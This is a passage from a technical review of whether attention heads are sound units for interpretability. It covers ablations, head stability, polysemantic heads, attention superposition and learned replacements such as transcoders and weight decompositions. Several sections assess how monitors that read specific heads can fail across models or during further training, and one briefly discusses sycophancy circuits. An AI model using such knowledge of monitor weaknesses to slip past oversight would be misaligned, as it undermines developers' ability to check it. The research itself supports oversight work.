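In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied how language models acquire abilities, using ten training runs at each of five sizes of Pythia, a family of openly released models. On a test of continuing a repeated sequence, all the runs with 160 or 410 million parameters eventually succeeded, at different points in training, while some smaller models never did. The researchers also took attention patterns from just after a model acquired an ability and inserted them into its previous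 checkpoint. Doing this for 16 heads recovered most of the ability, but no single head was enough.

They also trained one-layer models to compute output bits from sparse subsets of 16 input bits. In one case, two heads jointly learned the pattern for a single output bit. Extra width helped most when it was used to add heads, while widening each head gave diminishing returns beyond a minimum. This doesn't necessarily contradict Tokui's result, because the minimum is probably much higher for a head that has to pick out one of 262,144 tokens than for one that chooses among 16. Tokui's comparison also held the total width fixed.

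### Sharing keys and values

Grouped-query attention also changes the boundaries between heads, by having several heads share one set of keys and values. Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, argues that this sharing concentrates circuits in fewer places. The study compared three Pythia models with standard attention to three Qwen2.5 models with grouped-query attention, counting the ablations needed to destroy 80% of performance on a task.

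| Task | Pythia 160M, 1.4B, 6.9B | Qwen2.5 0.5B, 1.5B, 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right name | 5, 2, 3 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | none found, 22, 28 | 2, 6, 6 |
| Recalling facts that the whole family knows | 135, 50, 93 | 1, 1, 1 |

(For the smallest Qwen model's factual recall, the paper's text gives eight ablations where its table gives one.)

An ablation does different things in the two families. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, 12 heads share two sets of keys and values, so removing one set disrupts six heads, or half a layer. This alone can't explain a difference between 50 ablations and one, but the location of the ablation may also matter. In the two larger Qwen models, the decisive ablation for both names and facts was in the first layer. Removing half of that layer's attention could spoil the input to everything after it, much as silencing Nif disrupted birdsong even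 though Nif didn't supply the song. The control ablations were in other layers, so they don't rule this out. Venkatesh also acknowledges that the families differ in training data and methods, and that only matched models could isolate the effect of grouped queries.

Venkatesh suggests that monitors would behave more consistently on grouped-query models, but the stability behind this suggestion may come partly from the choice of test questions. In the Qwen models, the same heads mattered for the facts each model knew and for the easier set that all three knew. These shared facts made up 70% to 86% of what each Qwen model knew, compared with 32% and 24% for the two larger Pythia models, whose important heads changed between the two sets. In the smallest Pythia model the overlap was 92%, and the number of ablations was the same for both sets.

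### Carrying a monitor to another model

A monitor that reads particular heads is most likely to keep working when developers continue training the same model. Wu and colleagues found correlations above 0.8 between the retrieval scores of a base model's heads and those of its fine-tuned or extended versions. In Tokui's 0.6B models, nearly all the retrieval heads present before long-context training still qualified afterwards.

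Wu's correlations between model families were below 0.1. If the comparison matched heads by their position in the model, as the paper's heat maps suggest, we should expect low correlations even when both models have heads with the same roles, because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) accounted for this in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*. They repeatedly trained small models from different random starts and matched each head to the one with the most similar attention pattern in the same layer of another copy. In an eight-layer model, the average similarity of these best matches was about 1.0 in the first layer but only 0.70 in the fifth.

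Heads in the middle layers were generally the hardest to match. In deeper layers, the heads that varied most between copies tended to matter more than others in their layer. Matches worsened as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens, which is much shorter than most text a monitor would read. Training with weight decay, which keeps weights from growing too large, made heads more stable. The residual stream was more stable than the heads throughout. These models had at most 124 million parameters. The comparison covered only where heads attend, so Bali and colleagues may have missed heads that do the same job through different patterns.

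For a new model, developers would have to rerun the test that identified the heads, and a rule that selects a fixed share of heads could still fail. In Tokui's 0.6B models, a monitor that reads the top 5% of heads by retrieval score would read about five of the 96 narrow heads but only one of the 24 wide ones, although both versions have six or seven retrieval heads on average. Using the score threshold avoids this problem, but developers would still have to recheck the false alarm rate, since a wider head may respond to more unrelated things.

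## Heads that do several things and functions shared among heads

Calling a head "the refusal head" implies that it does nothing else and that no other head does the same job. Either claim can be false while the other is true. One head might handle refusals, dates and quotation marks by itself, or three heads might handle refusals together and do nothing else. A researcher would have to split up the head in the first case and study the three heads as a group in the second.

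### Several functions without superposition

If a neuron's activation is 3 both on French text and on baseball scores, later layers need other neurons to tell the two apart. But a head can write information about dates along one direction and about spelling along a perpendicular one, so a later component that reads only the date direction is unaffected by the spelling information. Luger and colleagues conclude that polysemantic heads come in two kinds, with and without superposition, and that any method for splitting heads into simpler units must handle both.

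The distinction also matters for monitoring. If a head's functions lie in separate directions, a probe can read the relevant direction and ignore the rest, even though the head as a whole is a poor signal to monitor. *Beyond Components* reports that single heads contain independent computations along separate singular directions. If the functions are in superposition, the probe may need to read several heads to tell them apart.

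### Three heads outside their original tasks

Three heads of Claude Haiku 3.5 illustrate why Luger and colleagues warn against judging a head by its behaviour on a narrow task.

One early-layer head was known for helping the model decide where to break a line. It attends from one line break to the previous one and, with help from heads in the layer before, computes the line's width. On ordinary text it also does two unrelated things. The model's tokenizer splits a year such as 1776 into "1" and "776", and the head attends from "776" back to "1". It also attends between the pieces of long words, such as from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability". These three behaviours covered most of the examples the researchers looked at.

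The head might still represent different tokens similarly, in which case the three behaviours would be one. To check, the researchers collected the head's queries, keys and outputs for the token pairs where it wrote most strongly, and plotted each set along its directions of greatest variation (principal component analysis). In all three plots the behaviours formed separate clusters. This is good but not conclusive evidence, because a direction with a lot of variation needn't affect the attention scores. A stronger test would be to build three heads, each with one of the behaviours, and show that together they reproduce the original. Nobody has done this, and it is unknown whether the head's functions involve superposition.

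The behaviour is simple, but when the researchers varied the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. They had seen no sign of this cutoff in the attention patterns or in the analysis of individual examples.

Another head had been identified on multiple-choice questions, where it attends to the correct answer and copies its label. None of the ordinary texts that activated it most strongly were multiple-choice questions, but the head behaved similarly in them. In dialogues and sentiment classification, for example, it attended to content that the model had marked as relevant and was about to repeat. Its OV circuit copied in every case, but its queries and keys responded to a different set of features each time, so the head could have one broad function or many narrow ones that follow the same template.

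To find out, the researchers passed the feature for "correct answer" through the head's key matrix and checked which other features ended up nearby. The closest ones represented other kinds of relevant content. These features are nearly at right angles in the residual stream, but the head maps them to similar keys and so treats them as similar. When the researchers ran the same test on the line-width head, by contrast, the features closest to a year were all about years. Luger and colleagues therefore think that the answer-selection head probably has a single function. They aren't fully convinced, because they checked only a handful of examples and haven't described the function precisely enough to test it.

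The third case is a middle-layer head that attends mostly between places, people and teams. From "Madrid" it attends to Messi rather than Modrić, even though Modrić played for Real Madrid. This suggested that the head avoids attending between things that belong together. The researchers wrote 185 sentences that listed five cities and said all were in a certain country, when one was not. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country to the foreign city than to any of the country's own cities.

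In the residual stream, the vectors for a country and its own cities point in somewhat similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of +0.17. After the head's query and key matrices (its QK circuit) transform them, the average falls to −0.47, while the average for cities in other countries is close to zero. A country's own cities therefore get the lowest attention scores.

The mechanism is real, but it accounts for only part of what the head does. Some of the ordinary text that activates the head has nothing to do with places, and in other text the head attends between places in the same region. In one example that looked like noise, the head put a weight of 0.87 from "Ivory Coast" to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh". The text was about a trip to Zambia, and an earlier head had copied information about Zambia from the name of a Zambian charity to the position of "a". When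 the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08. With the 51 other African countries, the median was 0.27. These results fit the idea that the head suppresses matches, but Ivory Coast was clearly an unusually strong case. The example also shows why attention patterns can be hard to interpret, since "a" mattered only because of what another head had written at that position.

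A score of 98% on purpose-built sentences therefore measures how reliably the head performs one function, but not how much of the head's overall behavior that function accounts for. A monitor built on such a head could do very well on the sentences used to develop it and then raise false alarms on unrelated text.

### How many heads have several functions

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to find out how common such heads are by examining all 144 heads of GPT-2 small. They trained a sparse autoencoder for each layer on the outputs of its 12 heads, joined end to end. Each feature it learned is a long vector with one slice per head. The share of feature *i* that belongs to head *k* is

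share = length of slice *k* / sum of the lengths of all 12 slices

For each head, the researchers took the ten features with the largest shares and judged by hand whether they were related. All ten were related in 14 heads. The other 130 heads, or about 90%, seemed to perform at least two different tasks.

They checked one of these heads, 10.2, without using the autoencoder. Its features suggested that it copies digits from earlier in the text and completes the random-looking strings at the end of web addresses. The researchers wrote test prompts for each task and ablated each head in layer 10. Removing 10.2 hurt performance the most on both tasks. Wang and colleagues had also classed 10.2 as a backup name mover, so it has at least three known roles, although copying names and copying digits may be the same thing.

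One confirmed head can't validate a judgement about 130 others. The standard for a single-purpose head was also strict: one odd feature in ten disqualified it, and roughly a fifth of the features in GPT-2 small weren't interpretable. If uninterpretable features counted as exceptions and occurred at random, a head with a single function would pass only 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of the time. But this can't be the main reason so few heads passed, because we would then expect about five heads with one or two exceptions for every head that passed, and there were only eight such heads in all.

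Kissane and colleagues acknowledge that the method could be wrong in both directions. A person looking at only ten features might miss a pattern that links them, and the autoencoder might have learned misleading features. But a head whose ten main features are related could have other functions further down the list, so the method can't prove that a head has only one. Human judgement also decides what counts as related. Someone who thinks Haiku's answer-selection head has one broad function would probably count more of GPT-2's heads as single-purpose too. The 90% figure is best taken as strong evidence that single-purpose heads are a minority in this model, not as a measurement of their share.

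GPT-2 small is also old and tiny by current standards. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) provides some evidence from newer models. It examines how heads link words when a model translates a sentence using the one before it. In models from the EuroLLM, Qwen and Gemma families, strengthening a single head's attention could improve translation for several relations between words, sometimes in different language pairs. The study calls these heads "general-purpose" and suggests that their output is useful for all of these tasks. If so, they are more like the answer-selection head than the line-width head.

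### Heads that only seem to do the same thing

Kissane's team also studied why models have so many induction heads. GPT-2 small has two in layer 5, numbered 5.1 and 5.5, which both continue repeated sequences and look redundant. Their features suggested that 5.1 needs a match of at least two tokens, as in "A B C … A B", while 5.5 needs only one.

The researchers tested this on random sequences by measuring how much attention each head paid to the token that should come next. In head 5.1, the average rose from below 0.3 with one matching token to over 0.7 with longer matches, while in head 5.5 it was already 0.7 with one matching token. They then took real text containing long matches and changed a word so that only one token still matched. Attention to the right token fell from 0.55 to 0.05 in head 5.1, but was still 0.43 in head 5.5.

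Either head can continue a long repeated sequence, but only head 5.5 can continue a sequence when the match is short. A pruning study that used long repeated sequences might well count the two heads as duplicates. Some of the redundancy found in pruning studies may come from tests too coarse to distinguish similar functions.

### A function that no single head performs

A function is harder to recognize when it exists only in the combination of several heads, much as two neurons in a monkey's brain can jointly carry information that neither carries alone. Researchers have mostly studied this possibility in toy models, which are small enough to work out the whole computation.

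The standard example of a function shared among heads uses skip-trigrams, rules of the form "if A appeared earlier and the current token is B, predict C". "Keep in mind" and "keep at bay" follow two such rules, and a single head can't learn both without also promoting "keep in bay". Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* describes one-layer models that had to learn more of these incompatible rules than they had heads. The models spread each rule over at least two heads, which the researchers called attention head superposition.

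Two months later, they had worked out how a simpler model with two heads solves the problem. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* explains the algorithm with numbered tokens, but it works the same way with words. Head 1 always attends to the current token and predicts as if "keep" had appeared, so at "in" it raises the score of "mind". Head 2 attends to "keep" if it is there and writes nothing. If "keep" is absent, head 2 attends to the current token and writes the exact opposite of head 1. With invented scores, the result for "mind" is:

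| Text | Head 1 | Head 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "keep … in" | +5 | 0 | +5 |
| "stay … in" | +5 | −5 | 0 |

Together, the two heads predict "mind" after "in" only if "keep" came earlier. Head 2 relies on the competition inside its softmax, where "keep" only has to score higher than the current token. The same two heads can implement more rules that start with "keep". To add "keep … under wraps", head 1 learns to raise "wraps" at "under", and head 2 learns to cancel that increase unless "keep" came earlier.

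Either head is easy to misinterpret by itself. Head 1 appears to predict "mind" after every "in", which the model as a whole doesn't do. Head 2 writes nothing in "keep … in", so deleting it has no effect on the sentences a researcher would choose for studying the rule. The deletion does damage only in sentences without "keep", where the model then wrongly predicts "mind" after "in". An ablation study restricted to examples of the rule would therefore miss Head 2, which is half of the mechanism.

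Once they understood the algorithm, the researchers were no longer certain that it should count as superposition. Superposition in the usual sense causes some interference between features, but these two heads can handle many rules without error, and the division of labour between them is easy to describe. The division is less tidy in trained models, where each head handles a subset of the rules instead of doing one of the two jobs.

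A later toy model comes closer to the usual sense. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), the researchers invented five attention features, each with its own attention pattern and OV circuit, and trained a model to reproduce their combined output with only two heads. Each head used a weighted mixture of the five patterns and the same mixture of the five OV circuits. Let **m**ᵢ be the pair of weights that feature *i* has in the two heads. Multiplying out the mixtures gives

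output = Σᵢ Σⱼ (**m**ᵢ · **m**ⱼ) × (pattern of feature *i*, OV circuit of feature *j*)

To get the right answer, **m**ᵢ · **m**ⱼ should be 1 when *i* = *j* and 0 otherwise. But the weight pairs are points in a plane, where only two directions can be at right angles to each other. If five directions of length 1 are evenly spaced, neighbours are 72 degrees apart and their dot product is 0.31, so each feature leaks into the others. The leak does little harm if one feature's OV circuit rarely responds to the information that another feature moves. This probably explains why the researchers tended to see superposition only when the OV circuits were sparse, meaning most of their entries were zero.

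However, the model leaves out the softmax, an important part of attention. It is given the five patterns and adds them up, whereas a real head has to produce its pattern through a softmax, which doesn't combine patterns by adding them. The toy model shows that superposition would be useful if heads could mix patterns freely, but it doesn't show that they can.

In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) studied a model with two attention layers, eight heads per layer and no MLPs. Each input contained two labelled images of handwritten characters and a third image to label, drawn from 12,800 kinds of character. By the end of training, the heads in the second layer attended to the label the model had learned for the third image and copied it. These heads seemed to do much the same thing when averaged over many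 inputs, but they differed on individual inputs, and none attended to the correct label perfectly. The researchers suspect that the model stores its thousands of labelling rules in superposition across the eight heads, but they call their evidence preliminary.

Earlier in training, the same heads were induction heads, which found the matching image in the input and copied the label next to it. When the model later switched to the labels it had memorized, the second layer hardly changed, but the heads in the first layer stopped attending to the previous token and began attending to the current one. When Singh and colleagues put the final second layer into earlier versions of the model, those versions behaved much as before. A head can therefore keep the same weights and take on a different function because its input has changed. Someone monitoring that head during further training would need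 to check its behaviour as well as its weights.

Researchers still disagree about the evidence for attention superposition in language models. Jermyn and colleagues report significant evidence for it from learned replacements for attention layers, while Luger and colleagues suspect that it occurs but know of no confirmed example. They would accept as an example a behaviour that makes no sense in any one head but becomes clear when several are viewed together. Haiku's line-breaking heads don't qualify because each is interpretable by itself, even though they produce a complex result together.

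### Independent computations in shared heads

A head in a language model may look uninterpretable because it has several functions, because it is one part of a larger mechanism, or because the researcher is looking for the wrong functions, and it is hard to tell which. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?*, a 2026 conference paper, avoids this problem by studying models whose correct computation is known in advance.

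The training data in this kind of work comes from a factored process, a set of small random processes running side by side. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, combined five of them. At each step, three of the processes each emit one of three symbols and the other two each emit one of four. Every combination becomes a single token, giving 3³ × 4² = 432 possible tokens. The transformer receives only the token numbers, which don't indicate that five separate processes produced them.

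To predict the next token, a model has to track what the past reveals about each of the five processes. This takes two numbers per process, so a model that represents the processes separately needs 10 dimensions, while one that represents every combination of their hidden states needs 3⁵ − 1 = 242. Shai and colleagues found that their transformers used about 10, with each process in its own subspace at right angles to the others. When the processes weren't fully independent, the models still learned a separated representation at first, even though it made their predictions worse.

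*When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* reports that heads can share processes, rather than each process having its own head, even though the representations are neatly separated. Whether they do depends partly on the processes' "spectrum" and the number of heads.

The spectrum describes how quickly, and in what way, old information about a process loses its value. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked this out for a process with three hidden states, which moves to each of the other two with probability *x* at every step. If the process was in state A *n* steps ago, the probability that it is in A now is

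1/3 + (2/3)(1 − 3*x*)ⁿ

With *x* = 0.15, the term in brackets is 0.55, so each token is a little more than half as informative as the one after it. In a trained one-layer model, the head's attention weights declined at the same rate.

If *x* is greater than 1/3, the term in brackets is negative. At *x* = 1/2, the process never stays in the same state. Being in A one step ago rules out A now, being there two steps ago raises the probability of A to 1/2, and being there three steps ago lowers it to 1/4. The same token should therefore count for or against A depending on its distance. A single head can't do this, because its attention weights are never negative and its OV circuit writes much the same vector for a token at any distance. Piotrowski and colleagues found that models with one head performed worse on such processes, and that adding a second head solved the problem. One head supplied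 the positive part of the alternating pattern and the other supplied the negative part, so the two heads shared one function and both were needed.

The number of heads matters for a related reason. Processes that lose information at the same rate call for the same attention pattern, so one head can serve them all and write its results into separate subspaces. This would be a polysemantic head without superposition. Processes with different rates need different patterns, and a model can build these by combining heads in more than one way. Here are two invented pairs of heads that do the same work for two processes, P and Q:

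| Head | Attention to current token | Attention to previous token | Strength of writing to P | Strength of writing to Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Head A specializes in one process and head B in another. Heads C and D each contribute to both processes, and their attention patterns don't reveal either one. The model's output is the same with either pair. But deleting head A would damage only the predictions about P, whereas deleting head C would damage the predictions that depend on either process.

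The 2026 paper introduces a measure called effective subspace attention to recover the common pattern. It combines the heads' attention weights with what their OV circuits write into a process's subspace. In this simplified example, that means multiplying each head's attention to a token by its strength of writing to the process, then adding up the results:

effective attention = Σ over heads (attention weight × strength of writing)

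For process P, the effective attention of heads C and D is 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.2 = 0.8 for the current token and 0 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.2 = 0.2 for the previous one. Heads A and B give the same values. Unlike ordinary attention weights, effective attention can be negative, so it can also describe the alternating pattern that needs two heads. In the paper's models, effective attention recovered the precise computation that theory predicted, even where the individual heads looked uninterpretable.

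This measure requires knowing the relevant subspaces, which aren't given in a language model. They may also be less tidy there. *Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models* (2026) tracked several independently changing variables in ordinary pretrained models and found that their subspaces overlapped and weren't at right angles. Heads may be mixed in a similar way. Bushnaq and colleagues split a small language model into learned parts and found that most parts of the query and key matrices had some weight in every head, which they consider weak evidence of computation across heads.

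*Gotta Catch them all* (2026) found a similar mismatch between representations and heads in sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear. The paper distinguishes three modes of sycophancy, which depend on largely the same heads. One mode has a very compact representation in the residual stream, and adding just its strongest directions there reproduces nearly all of the behaviour. Yet the study found no head selectively responsible for it. A developer could plausibly monitor or steer this mode through a few directions, but deleting any single head would not remove it while leaving the other modes intact.

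## Learned units that replace the head

If one head can do several jobs and one job can involve several heads, researchers may do better to learn new units from the model. They usually train a second network to reproduce an attention layer using many small units, only a few of which are active on any token. They can then check whether each unit falls inside one head or draws on several. The main methods handle the attention pattern differently, but each either keeps the original heads' softmaxes or builds new heads much like the originals.

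### Features carried by several heads

A transcoder is a network that predicts a layer's output from its input, using a large dictionary of features. Ordinary transcoders work on one position at a time, which suits MLPs but can't represent attention. Jermyn and colleagues therefore built multi-token transcoders, in which each feature works as follows:

1. An encoder computes the feature's activation aⱼ at every position j from the residual stream there.
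2. The feature moves these activations to position i with an attention pattern of its own, which is a weighted sum of the real heads' patterns: bᵢ = Σⱼ (Σₕ wₕ Aʰᵢⱼ) aⱼ.
3. A decoder adds bᵢ times a fixed vector to the predicted output.

The weights wₕ, called head loadings, show how much the feature relies on each head, and they can be negative. The team trained transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model. Many features attended in recognizable ways, including one that picked out surprising items, such as the few 2s in a list of 1s. Induction features relied mostly on the heads already known to perform induction.

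Jermyn and colleagues then trained a version in which each feature could use only one head. At the same error, this version usually needed two to four times as many active features, and its features more often linked unrelated tokens. They took this as moderate evidence for attention superposition.

This result is good evidence that combinations of heads describe the layer more compactly, but duplicated heads could produce some of the same effect. If two heads both attend to the previous token and write the same information, one multi-head feature can describe both, while the restricted version needs two. The feature count would then double even though neither head has a second function.

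The team also found signs of representations that span layers. They trained sparse autoencoders on the heads' value vectors in layers 4 and 10, which contained the clearest induction heads. At the same error, an autoencoder trained on both layers needed about half as many active features as two separate ones combined. Some of this reduction may come from information that persists in the residual stream. If the information that a token is a surname stays in the stream from layer 4 to layer 10, heads in both layers can read it, and the joint autoencoder has to represent it only once, even if the heads aren't working together.

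A bigger limitation is that multi-token transcoders reuse the original heads' attention patterns. They can show what information moves and between which positions, but not why a head attended where it did. When a model answers a multiple-choice question, for example, the decisive step is selecting which answer to attend to, and the transcoder does not explain that selection.

Jermyn and colleagues had first tried to replace the whole layer with many simple heads that learned their own patterns. Some of these heads were interpretable, but the team couldn't get the training to work well. They also tried to rebuild attention patterns from matched pairs of query and key features. About a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction, however many others were available, and the rebuilt patterns still didn't match the real ones closely. The team suspected that no reasonable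 number of these pairs would be enough to reproduce the real patterns.

### Thousands of narrow heads

He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, had more success with units that learn their own attention patterns. Their method, low-rank sparse attention, replaces a layer's heads with thousands of units that each write along a single direction, and uses only the most active units on each token.

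| Per layer | Pythia-160M | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads | 12 | 32 |
| Learned units | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
| Units active per token | 64 | 128 |
| Separate sets of query and key weights | 96 | 256 |

The units are narrow only in their OV circuits. Performance dropped when the researchers made the QK circuits narrower than in the original heads, so they kept the full width. To save parameters, they had 64 or 128 units share each set of query and key weights. He and colleagues point out that such a group is almost identical to an ordinary head, except that only some of its output directions are active at a time. In Pythia, the method in effect replaced 12 heads with 96 sparser ones. Units in the same group often do related things, but in some groups they have no obvious connection.

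Some of the units are very specific. When Llama processes "36+62=", three units carry the first number to the end of the prompt. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, so only 36 fits all three. The units did about as well as sparse autoencoder features in automated interpretability tests on Pythia.

About a quarter of the learned units drew on several of the original heads. For example, one unit in Pythia performs induction only for the word "you" and is split almost equally between two heads in the same layer. Both are recognizable induction heads, so a researcher who studied either one would still have found the broader function, induction.

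The other three quarters presumably each belong mostly to one head. This mildly supports treating heads as boundaries, but not giving each head a single label, because 6,000 units shared among 12 heads is an average of 500 per head.

Those 500 units may not be 500 separate functions. An induction head can copy almost any word, which takes many output directions, while each learned unit has only one. He and colleagues found separate induction units for last names, for abbreviations, for Italian and for words that follow "and" or "with". Jermyn's team likewise found groups of induction features with nearly identical head loadings. Luger and colleagues object that such methods split functions that might be better understood as single behaviours. If they are right, the number of units and the share that cross heads both depend partly on how finely the method divides the layer. For a function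 like general copying, the original head may be the better unit.

### Why a head attends where it does

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, kept the original heads and explained their attention scores in terms of learned features. They used sparse autoencoders to write the residual stream at the query position as a sum of features fᵢ with activations aᵢ, and at the key position as a sum of features gⱼ with activations bⱼ. Leaving out the scaling, the biases and whatever the autoencoders miss, the attention score is

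score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (W_Q fᵢ) · (W_K gⱼ)

Each term is the contribution of one pair of features, which the researchers call a QK attribution. In one example, Claude Haiku 3.5 reads about "Aunt Mary Sue" and later has to continue "Aunt Mary". The pairs that matter look like this (the numbers are invented):

| | Key: token after "Mary" | Key: name of an aunt or uncle |
|---|---|---|
| Query: "Mary" | 3 | 0 |
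| Query: name of an aunt or uncle | 0 | 2 |

The head attends to "Sue" for two separate reasons, which add up to a score of 5. A rank-one QK circuit could not produce this table, because each entry would be the product of one number for its row and one number for its column. If both diagonal entries were nonzero, the other two would be too. The real table has more independent interactions, which may explain why Jermyn's simple pairs and He's narrow QK circuits both did badly.

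Kamath and colleagues also computed how much each head contributed to every link between features at different positions. On a similar prompt about "Aunt Sally", they selected the 3% to 10% of heads that contributed most. They removed the feature for names of aunts and uncles from the token "Sally", but only as an input to those heads' QK circuits. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for an aunt instead. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they got the same effect by changing fewer than half as many heads. They suspect that some of the other heads otherwise compensate by changing where they attend, which would be a form of self-repair.

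Another experiment was more favourable to small sets of heads. When Haiku is asked whether a banana is yellow, some heads attend from the colour to "banana" if the two match, and others do so if they don't. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the heads' query inputs flipped the answer from yes to no, and scaling the output of a single head could also flip it. The same heads distinguished correct sums, such as 18+5=23, from incorrect ones. This suggests that they check more generally whether things match, although the researchers warn that a head may have other roles on prompts they didn't study.

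QK attributions explain a head's score for one token, but the softmax compares that score with the scores of all the other tokens. A full explanation would also need to cover why the other tokens scored lower, and the researchers still have to look for that by hand. In a later small-scale study along these lines, *Tracing Feature Circuits*, nuppal (2026) trained transcoders to rebuild the attention patterns of GPT-2's heads from learned query and key features, with roughly 10 to 20 active per token. All the heads in a layer share these features, but the method still computes a separate pattern for each head.

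### Splitting the weights

All of these methods learn features from a model's activations. Bushnaq and colleagues, half of them at the interpretability company Goodfire, instead split the model's own weights into pieces that add up to the original. They applied this to a language model with 67 million parameters and four layers, each with six heads. They write each weight matrix as

W = Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ + Δ

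where Δ is a small remainder. Each piece u_c v_cᵀ has rank one, so it reads a single direction v_c and writes a single direction u_c. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns. In a query or key matrix, u_c has 768 entries, 128 for each of the six heads, and nothing in the method confines a piece to one head.

Many sets of pieces add up to the same matrix, so training has to select a set that matches how the model works. A second network gives each piece an importance *g* between 0 and 1 at each token. The researchers then multiply each piece by a number *m* from *g* to 1, so a piece with an importance of 1 stays at full strength, while one with an importance of 0 can have any strength from zero to full. The model's output should stay close to the original for any combination of these multipliers.

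The method can't test every combination because there are far too many, so it tries some at random and uses an optimizer to search for others that do as much damage as possible. Further penalties favour pieces that are rarely important and keep the remainder small.

Unlike its predecessors, the method searches for combinations of removals that do damage. Suppose piece A adds 5 to a token's score and piece B subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, so a test that removes all the supposedly unimportant pieces at once would let the method discard both. The adversarial search would find that removing only B shifts the score by 5, so both must count as important. Ordinary ablation can also miss heads whose effects cancel.

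The same requirement discourages the method from creating a separate piece for every kind of input. Dictionaries are usually not unique, and in the transcoders that Bushnaq's team trained for comparison, the number of features used grew almost in proportion to the number available. When the team varied the capacity of their own method from half to four times the standard size, the number of pieces in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000. This stability is an advantage, but other sets of pieces are still possible. The researchers acknowledge that rank-one pieces and a penalty on frequent use are only one way to define simplicity, and they have no reason to think it is the best.

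The main decomposition uses about 10,000 pieces, of which 205 are important on an average token. With all the pieces present, the prediction error is 2.72, compared with 2.71 for the original model. With only the important ones, it is between 2.94 and 3.02, which the original model reached after 8% to 12% of its training. A search for combinations of "unimportant" pieces that damage the output changes it moderately after 20 steps, but after 160 steps the output bears little relation to the original, so some of these combinations still matter a great deal.

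### One mechanism for looking back, in several heads

Bushnaq and colleagues looked most closely at the second attention layer. By the usual measure it has one "previous token head", which puts about 60% of its attention on the token before. The decomposition gives a different picture. The layer has 15 query pieces and 48 key pieces in use, and the largest of each are important on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens. Together they contribute

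(v_Q · xᵢ)(v_K · xⱼ) × (u_Qʰ · R u_Kʰ)

to the attention score of head *h*, where R is the rotation that depends on the distance between positions i and j. The first two factors are the same for every head. The last one can differ, but in most of the heads it is largest for nearby tokens and becomes weak or negative further back. That is what we would expect if this one pair of pieces made several heads attend to recent tokens.

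To test this, the researchers removed query pieces one at a time. Removing the largest sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in all the heads that normally attended strongly to them. Removing any other piece made no visible difference. On individual prompts, deleting only the pair's contribution to the attention scores had a similar effect, including in heads with moderate attention to recent tokens. Ablating whole heads could have shown that several heads attend to recent tokens, but not that they do so through the same pair of pieces.

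The query piece also works with another key piece, which responds to punctuation, line breaks and words such as "the" and "and". Together they make most of the heads attend to earlier boundaries in the text. Some heads attend to a nearby boundary, and one attends much further back. Removing the query piece should therefore disrupt this behaviour as well as the first, so the query-key pair is a better unit than either piece alone.

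The heads that attend to earlier tokens don't seem to be duplicates. The researchers found that different heads' OV circuits read parts of the residual stream that overlap about as much as they would for random matrices, and sometimes less. So the heads probably collect different information from the same recent tokens, although the researchers describe these effects as weak.

Other behaviours are more concentrated in a single head. One query piece responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems", and works with key pieces for "it" and "there" to detect phrases like "it is" and "there are". Nearly all of its weight is in two heads, and mostly in one of them, so that head is a reasonable approximation for this behaviour. Attending to recent tokens hardly depends on what the tokens are, so it may be unusually easy to spread across heads, and we shouldn't assume that more specialized behaviours are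 spread as widely.

### A hand edit

The team also edited the model by hand. In an MLP they found a piece that is active on the first character of emoticons such as ":)" but hardly at all on colons elsewhere. They changed what it writes so that the model would predict "o" next and turn every emoticon into a surprised face. If *u* and *v* are the piece's original directions, **o** is the direction that raises the score of "o", and α is the strength of the edit, the new matrix is

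W′ = W − (*u* + α**o**)*v*ᵀ

This replaces the old piece with −α**o***v*ᵀ. The sign is negative because this piece has a negative activation on emoticons. The edit worked without further training.

For comparison, the researchers trained small updates to the same matrix with LoRA, a standard fine-tuning method that needs little compute. An update trained on 10 examples disturbed the text near emoticons less than the hand edit did, but it was no better on text in general. With 947 examples, LoRA was better on both measures. The researchers admit that they cherry-picked the task because the model had a few pieces devoted to emoticons. Hand editing could still be useful where labelled examples are scarce. But this edit changed an MLP, so it gives no evidence that pieces of attention weights are easier to edit than heads.

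### What would count as confirmation

A month after Bushnaq and colleagues at Goodfire published their paper, Luger and colleagues wrote that attention superposition had no confirmed example in a real language model. This conflicts with the Goodfire paper less than it seems to, because Bushnaq and colleagues claim only that some computations involve several heads. They use "superposition" only for layers that spread computations over fewer heads than there are computations, and they say this might not happen in general.

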